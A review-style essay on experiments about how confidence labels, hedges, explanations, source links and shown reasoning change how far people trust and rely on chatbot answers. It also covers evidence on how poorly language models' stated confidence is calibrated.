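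But the range gave readers more information than the sentence did. It showed that the estimate was unlikely to be off by more than about 5%, while readers of the sentence had to guess how large the error might be. The experiments therefore compare a precise statement with a vague one as much as numbers with words. Lower trust is also not necessarily a mistake. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had not realised a figure was uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they know.

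Readers also paid little attention to how much uncertainty there was. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, and neither did changing "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". Calling a figure "estimated" had no detectable effect on how certain it seemed, either online or in a test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. The BBC readers noticed a range around the unemployment rate (3.7% to 4.1%), but it did not reduce their trust.

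These studies dealt with the size of a quantity, but a chatbot's confidence is usually about whether its answer is right, and people disagree on what such a number means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI at least weekly. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

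### Words and percentages on the same chatbot answer

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. One recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

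Some participants saw no indication of confidence or sources. Others saw high or low confidence expressed in one of four ways:

- a label under the answer, such as "high confidence"
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a phrase in the answer itself, such as "Plant experts agree", along with icons for sources

A further group saw the source icons alone.

High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. This effect did not differ significantly between the four formats, so there was no sign that people responded more to the gap between 85% and 30% than to the gap between "high" and "low". But people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw labels, by about 0.13 standard deviations, possibly because "high confidence" suggests a figure above 85%.

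An effect of 0.15 points is small, but it was as large as the effect of the answer being correct. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer could therefore offset most of the little doubt people had about it.

Warren and colleagues did not measure reliance, so the ratings do not show whether anyone would have watered the plant daily. The indicators also stopped making a significant difference to trust once people learned whether the answer was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's similar finding that a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. Someone who uses a system often and finds out how its answers turn out may therefore come to ignore the indicators, but someone who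 asks a single medical question has no track record to use instead.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured how people use hedged answers. In September 2023, they asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given that July, with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

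One of these groups saw no hedged answers. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the answer was identical. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
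|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Said they used the linked sources | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | – |
| Said they searched the internet themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Average time per question (minutes) | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

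The people without AI never saw its answers but independently reached the same ones 58.4% of the time. The group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group that saw no hedges, and was right significantly more often. The impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either measure.

Kim and colleagues may be right to conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. They differed most clearly in their willingness to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company might therefore be reluctant to adopt first-person hedges, even though they looked more protective.

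Hedges did not significantly change how much each group checked sources overall. People in the first-person group, however, more often reported searching the internet when an answer had a hedge (34%) than when it did not (23%). People probably checked the linked sources less than they reported. In the raw data, they said they had used the links for roughly two-thirds of the answers but clicked on one for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as using them.

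### When hedges help and when they hurt

Kim and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis that separated the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

| Group and type of answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
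| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer without a hedge cut people's accuracy from 65% to 33%. Adding a hedge reduced this loss, but about half of the people who saw a hedged wrong answer still adopted it.

People in the first-person group also rejected more of the wrong answers without a hedge than people who never saw hedges (44% against 33%). An occasional "I'm not sure" may have made them more careful with every answer. The impersonal group showed no such pattern, and the difference could be due to chance.

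The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so doubting it was unusually useful. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, adding such hedges at random would lower their accuracy on the hedged answers by about 9 points. First-person hedges would lower it by about 2 points. But if the system hedged only when it was wrong, the hedges would only raise accuracy.

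*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another study in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. One would expect this if the hedges carried little information about which answers were wrong.

### Confident wording in four languages

Strengtheners carry the opposite risk. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. One question, for example, was about the capital of Kiribati. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

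When the opening was a strengthener, people chose to rely on the answer 65% of the time, averaged across the four languages. To estimate how often this would lead them into error, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two rates:

risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

The first rate came from a separate test, in which the researchers told language models to include an expression of confidence in their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The models were GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

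| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Risk, smallest Llama model | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence expressions were weak, but this may not make it safer, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so readers may treat it as politeness rather than a warning, and a hedge that works in English may lose much of its effect when translated into Japanese.

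However, the risk figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English, 53% in German and at most 41% in Japanese. Given these rates, about 3% of all English answers would be strongly worded, wrong and relied upon, compared with about 5% in German and no more than 5% in Japanese. Japanese no longer stands out on this measure, although it leaves out wrong answers that people would accept despite a hedge.

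Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally. That was bound to be true in the experiment because participants never saw the answers. In ordinary use, some people would recognise a mistake.

Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners. Models seldom comment on their confidence unless asked. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research by Ulmer and colleagues, which similarly found that models favour helpful, decisive answers and hedge little. The most common form of overconfidence may therefore be a plain answer that doesn't mention confidence at all.

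### General warnings and partial highlights

Many chatbots display a standing warning that they can make mistakes. Because the warning is the same for every answer, it cannot help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice under different disclaimer conditions. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and participants reported that the disclaimers influenced them moderately (3.25 out of 5). The high average trust suggests that disclaimers did not put people off the advice, but an average across all conditions cannot show how much any one disclaimer lowered trust.

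In *Designing for Conversational System Trustworthiness*, Schmitt, Wambsganss and Janson (2022) gave 104 users a chatbot that answered questions about a graduate course, with its confidence set at either 70% or 90%. Some users also saw a statement explaining this confidence. Neither the setting nor the statement significantly affected trust, though people who saw the statement did better at finding information. The experiment may not directly test the effect of stated percentages.

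But the percentage also set the confidence level the chatbot had to reach in its interpretation of a question before it replied, so the 70% version answered more readily and was more likely to misinterpret the question. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of displaying a different number. The chatbot was also the same pre-ChatGPT type as the one in the housing search.

More detailed displays can backfire too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments, for the relations within an answer, and for the whole answer. Showing it for words made people agree with the AI more but no better at detecting errors. When people saw uncertainty for relations, they clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they felt the display replaced their own checking. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer made people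 less confident in their final answers. The colour coding that Spatharioti and colleagues tested did prompt more checking, but the conditions were favourable.

### How good are the numbers?

The case for numbers holds only if a model can produce meaningful ones. The simplest way to get a number is to ask the model how confident it is, but the model generates its reply the same way it generates any other text.

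*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, answered multiple-choice questions and then reported their confidence, either by choosing one of ten labelled categories or by giving a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also recorded a figure users normally don't see, the probability each model assigned to its chosen option while generating the answer.

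The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and one that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones gets 1.

| Source of the confidence score | Range across models and tests |
|---|---|
| Labelled categories | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.62 to 0.80 |

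Confidence categories and numerical scores were about equally weak. In one case, Gemma 4 gave more than 98% of its answers a score of 100, which makes the score useless for deciding which answers to check.

Kumaran then showed each model its earlier answer and let it either pass the answer on to a user or reply "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A stated "95%" may therefore mainly indicate that the model would give the same answer again even if it could say "I don't know". A patient checking a dose needs to know how likely the answer is to be right.

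In one test, a model wrongly expressed certainty far more often in numbers than in words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model can't tell from this whether the pencil is in the blue box, so it should express uncertainty. In 300 puzzles of this kind, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words such as "is" or "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

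Part of this large gap may come from how the researchers measured confidence. They counted only a score of 5 as certain, and they asked the model for a score without an answer, so a 5 could conceivably express certainty that the puzzle has no definite answer. The result also comes from one small model with its reasoning mode off, and Mazzaccara and colleagues cite evidence that overconfidence is lower in larger models and with step-by-step reasoning.

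The numbers also mislead more on harder questions, where users would most need a warning. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small models that anyone can download. On a hard exam with ten options per question, five models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, yet their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier tests, the stated numbers were often about as well calibrated as the models' internal probabilities, and sometimes better.

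These tests do not show that a percentage must be misleading. A developer could compare a model's scores with its record on similar questions and adjust the scores to match, much as a user of System C might learn to read "90%" as a warning. Adjustment can correct scores that are consistently too high, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same score. The internal probabilities in Kumaran's experiment are a better starting point, and a designer could present them in words or in numbers. But many widely used products do not make such probabilities available, so people outside the company have only the model's own statement of its confidence.

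## Do longer answers, explanations and sources change what people accept?

Chatbots usually explain their answers, even when nobody asks them to. In experiments that kept the answer the same and added text around it, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources made people more selective, although most people never opened them. In one recent experiment, explanations made no clear difference to what people accepted, possibly because everyone could open the evidence with one click.

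### More words, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares model confidence with human confidence. Model confidence is the internal probability the model assigns to its answer. Human confidence is a reader's estimate, based on the model's text, of the chance that the answer is right.

The 301 participants each judged 40 answers. Some saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

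In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations but picked up little of the information that the models' internal probabilities contained about which answers were wrong. On the measure Kumaran used for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the models' probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 and the readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. Guessing would score 0.5.

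The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations' confidence (low, medium or high) and length (long, short or shortest). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the stated confidence, without reasons.

Readers were more confident with short explanations than with none, and more confident still with long ones. But their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with the nine-word version (0.57).

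The models wrote new text for each version, and the longer texts gave more reasons as well as more words. The experiment therefore shows that extra reasoning of this kind reassured people without informing them, but it does not isolate the effect of word count.

It also gives little evidence about decisions. On the exam questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers, regardless of how confident they felt.

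### Explanations and sources on the same answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people adopted the answers. In a preregistered experiment in August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight questions with two options each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

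Each question came with a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. The replies varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation and included three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. They could open the links but were asked not to search the internet themselves.

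| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up when the AI was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

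When people got only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the wrong answers to the chosen questions tended to sound more plausible.

Averaged over replies with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with the AI by about 9 percentage points when it was right and 7 points when it was wrong. By a rough calculation, each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, and such a question might have exposed an error.

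Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points on average and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. The increase for right answers was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002 for replies without an explanation).

The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and people did best with sources alone, answering 52.6% of questions correctly, compared with 47.7% with explanations alone. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would do better with explanations alone than with sources alone (72.1% against 69.2%), because agreeing with the AI would usually give the right answer. They would do best with both, at 74.2%.

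### Unopened links and missed contradictions

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the links closed and 19.5% when there were no links. Some of this difference may be because more careful people opened more links. Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, although the researchers found the sources relevant and generally accurate.

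Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, the country has more than two thirds of South America's population, but the figures it gave were about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

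Asking for more explanation may not help much either. In a preliminary study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then answered them again using suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation. They gave the same answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

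An earlier experiment found a larger effect on wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Each person judged 20 claims, which other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly. The participants were split into five groups of 16, and each group received a different kind of help.

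| Help given | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate overall with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took them one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

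The passages came to nearly 1,900 words per claim, far more than the explanations, yet they led to fewer errors on these claims. More text therefore does not always increase over-reliance. The passages gave evidence without a verdict, so readers had to reach their own conclusion. Because the explanations also gave a verdict, the experiment cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of being told the answer.

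Giving arguments for both sides removed much of the harm from wrong explanations, but also much of the benefit of right ones. Combining passages with an explanation did not significantly reduce over-reliance in Si and colleagues' test (43% versus 35%, p = 0.15), although they say in their introduction that it did.

Later experiments suggest that the problem is not limited to GPT-3.5. Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o and told participants after every decision whether they had been right, but participants still followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the most extreme version seemed to increase it less than the neutral explanation did, so giving reasons may matter more than arguing forcefully.

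In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text did not. Relevant experience did little to prevent this. When the reasoning appeared without highlights, over-reliance scores were 0.75 for tutors and 0.80 for people recruited online, and the difference was not significant.

### Evidence within one click

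*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking much easier. Its 208 participants each judged eight claims with help from an AI system that was right on half of them. For every claim, they saw the system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

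One group got only the verdict and percentage. Another got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
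| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance, on participants' confidence in their decisions or on their trust in the system. However, people accepted wrong verdicts 4 points more often with a verdict explanation than with none, close to the 4.6 points that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found for replies without sources. With about 70 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

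It does show that people check more when checking is easy. All but three participants opened some evidence, whereas most of Theta's users never opened a link. But explanations replaced some of this checking, since people who had one were much less likely to open both documents every time. They may have learned enough from the explanation and a single document, or accepted the explanation's account of the evidence without checking it.

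The setting also encouraged caution. Participants could ask for more research without having to do it, and the instructions described all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Someone using a chatbot at work has to spend time on any further research and may find poor sources.

The study's results on trust contradict each other. Trust correlated positively with following the AI across all participants (0.425), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative (−0.17 to −0.35). The groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance, so differences between them cannot plausibly explain the reversal, and at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

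### Showing the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Showing these steps gives users much more text and, in principle, more chances to find a mistake. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that widely used products such as ChatGPT often hide or condense the steps, so most users have no established way to inspect them. Eight of the nine users surveyed for that paper said they reviewed the steps sometimes or often, but the researchers had chosen people who knew these models well.

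People who see a model's reasoning may still miss its flaws. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on reasoning with and without planted errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed, and readers with higher agreement and trust detected fewer errors. This is a correlation, so readers may have trusted the model because they missed the error. They were especially bad at noticing missing steps, perhaps because people fill in such gaps themselves, as they do in everyday arguments.

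Visible reasoning can also vary in style. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested a chatbot that displayed its "thinking" for five seconds before replying to someone's personal problem. The study varied whether this text emphasised emotional support or expertise, and measured how people perceived the chatbot rather than whether they caught mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses measures closer to reliance, including whether readers can find the faulty step and whether their trust follows the evidence they can see.

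Dense text can make this kind of inspection harder. In the qualitative study *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues such as fluency and structure, and let well-written wrong answers pass. The study did not compare long and short versions of the same answer, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how much length contributes.

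### Reasons a reader can check

Some explanations help readers discover that an answer is wrong, while others only make it sound reasoned. Steyvers and colleagues used an exam question about two carts that collide and stick together. In a confident explanation, GPT-3.5 correctly said that both carts then have the same velocity, but added that velocity is "conserved in collisions". That is false, because the moving cart would lose a quarter of its speed. A reader who doesn't know physics would miss the error, and would find the same sentence just as convincing in support of a wrong answer.

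The explanation about Brazil was easier to test. Anyone who divides 213 million by 430 million gets just under half, not two thirds. The saliency maps in the X-ray study may have helped in a similar way when they highlighted an irrelevant part of the lung. But an explanation that contains a checkable error only helps people who check it, and some may not think that is worth the effort.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tried to reduce that effort for claims about data. If a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their carts, their system lets a user point at the number and see how the chatbot calculated it. In this example, the chatbot selected those visitors, found that 67.3% had put something in their cart and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure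 from the first. Law and colleagues call these links citations, although they lead to steps in the analysis rather than to outside sources.

Two experiments had 90 participants each, all with jobs involving data analysis. Participants rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate) and saw citations, the computer code behind the claims, or no explanation. All the claims were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

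| Average rating | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct claims | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Second experiment, correct claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Second experiment, wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

Citations and code raised the ratings of correct claims by similar amounts. In the first experiment, 17 of the 30 people who saw code had no coding experience or were beginners, so some may have found the code reassuring without being able to follow it.

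People shown citations rated wrong claims far lower than the other groups did. However, the citation version marked each wrong claim in red and highlighted the conflicting figure or step, while the code version had no marks like these. The low ratings show that people believed accurate warnings, but they don't show whether people could find errors themselves. A real system would have to detect the errors first, and any error it missed would appear with the same reassuring citation as a correct claim.

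The code group's results are better evidence that people can find errors by checking. Nothing pointed out the mistakes to this group, yet it rated wrong claims significantly lower than people with no explanation did. On average, though, the group was undecided about these claims rather than convinced they were wrong.

Companies may have little incentive to make errors this visible. In the second experiment, people with citations rated the chatbot significantly less reliable overall than people with code did (0.77 against 1.80), although both groups saw the same number of wrong claims.

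## Why would the form of an answer change how far it is trusted?

People may accept an answer in one form and question it in another for at least five reasons. They may treat a chatbot as they would a person, assume that an answer is true because it is easy to read, or think they understand a subject because the explanation was smooth. They may also skip a check that takes too much effort, or never see the facts that would make them doubt the answer. All five explanations can be tested. The effort explanation has the strongest direct support, from experiments that varied how hard it was to check an answer. Persuasion experiments suggest that the facts a chatbot supplies matter more than how human it seems.

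### Habits from human conversation

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first chatbot at MIT between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program looked for key words in what people typed and applied rules linked to those words. Its DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist by turning statements back into questions. To Weizenbaum's surprise, many users reported emotional exchanges with it, and some wanted privacy to confide in it (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*).

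In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond socially to computers with human characteristics. *Talking body* summarises early experiments in which people liked a computer more when it was labelled a teammate, and preferred computers that flattered them. Nass and Youngme Moon later called these responses "mindless", meaning that people apply social habits without first deciding that a machine deserves them.

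The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to cooperate, which includes trying to be truthful and giving the information the listener needs. If chatting with a machine triggers this expectation, people are likely to believe its statements more readily than the same statements on a page, and to be more suspicious when it refuses to answer.

Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater tested the second prediction in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*. In their first experiment, with 1,811 people, some participants learned from either a listing or a recorded phone call that a restaurant's hygiene grade was missing. They were much less willing to eat there after the call than after the listing, and less willing still if the employee paused before declining to give the grade. Conversations with Google Assistant had a similar effect, both as recordings and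 as chat screenshots. In the third experiment, about half of the 801 participants learned that a dog walker had not enabled customer references, either on a screen or from the assistant in the same words. Those who heard it from the assistant were less likely to hire him and more likely to remember that the references were missing.

These results fit Grice's account, but every conversation included a warning that something was missing. A chatbot can leave out a fact without warning its user.

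The broader theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA) has had mixed results. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* reports that a direct replication found no social response to desktop computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* points out that the original participants used computers mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. If novelty caused the effect, the effect should also fade as people get used to chatbots.

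Making a chatbot more human-like does not reliably increase trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people entrusted the same number of points to more and less human-like chatbots. The conversational format itself may matter more. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found that false health texts seemed more credible as a chatbot reply than as an article, with similar results for a forum post. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, social presence partly explained the credibility of the chat formats, but the researchers did not vary social presence separately.

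### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. The usual explanation is that people notice how easily they take in a statement, interpret this ease as familiarity, and treat familiarity as a sign of truth.

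On this account, credibility should depend on processing fluency, so a format that is harder to take in should be less credible, and two equally easy formats should be equally credible. Anderl and colleagues' participants found speech harder to process than text but at least as credible, which contradicts the first prediction. Huschens and colleagues also found that people rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer than Wikipedia's but no more trustworthy.

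Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of the second prediction in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, giving 43 people the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. Participants rated the essay and the chat equally easy to follow (4.64 out of 5), and average trust was similar (3.50 for the essay and 3.64 for the chat). But 79% of chat users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of essay readers, a significant difference. Ease cannot explain that gap, although finding a topic important is not the same as believing a claim about it.

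Fluency may still affect how credible a person finds a text, but it does not explain why people would find a chat more credible than an equally readable page.

### Mistaking an explanation for understanding

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. After trying to explain the items, participants rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

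These participants overestimated what they knew before anyone had explained it to them. Applying the illusion to chatbot answers also requires that readers who can follow an explanation assume they could produce or check it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who watch a video explanation are especially likely to overestimate their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

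If this accounts for over-reliance, explanations should increase people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding. People who have to explain the answer themselves should then become less confident and less willing to accept errors. The language-model group in He and colleagues' loan study partly fits the first prediction, since its members spent the most time but identified the AI's main reasons less accurately than dashboard users. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that explanations made people less interested in asking a follow-up question.

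In another setting, Alavi and colleagues also found a gap between how much people felt they had learned and how much they knew. People who played a game reported learning less than people who read an essay, but they scored higher on a quiz a day later. No one in these studies was asked to explain a chatbot's answer before accepting it, so the second prediction remains untested here.

### When checking is worth the effort

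Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it, and will tend to choose whichever option offers the best return for the effort. A simplified rule for when to check an answer is:

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of missing the error > cost of checking

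Suppose a loan officer believes that one in ten of the model's verdicts is wrong, and that missing an error would lead to an hour of extra work. If checking always reveals the error, each verdict is worth up to six minutes of checking. The way a verdict is displayed can affect whether the officer checks it by changing how much effort checking takes or how likely an error seems.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their reasoning in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, which was right 80% of the time, and showed the route to it as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

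| Change | Effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of a small one, with no explanation | More |
| Route drawn on the maze instead of no explanation | No clear difference for small or medium mazes; less for large ones |
| Route drawn on the maze instead of written beside it | Less for medium and large mazes |
| Part of the route beyond the wall shown in blue | None accepted, among 15 people |
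| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Less |

The drawn and written routes gave the same directions, but readers of the written one ("left, up, right") had to match each word to a position on the maze. The written route did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. A designer who turns a visual explanation into words can therefore remove its benefit, even when the information stays the same.

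In the last experiment, people chose between a larger payment for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller payment for solving one with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment to find how much money people would give up for the explanation. People gave up more for explanations of medium mazes than of small ones, and more for a drawn route than a written one. This suggests people valued explanations that saved them effort.

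Mazes are an unusually favourable test because the explanation contains everything needed to verify the answer, whereas a highlighted income figure is not enough to verify that an applicant will repay a loan. Vasconcelos and colleagues also used perfect explanations and avoided human-like features, so their results show that effort matters but do not show whether it matters more than social cues.

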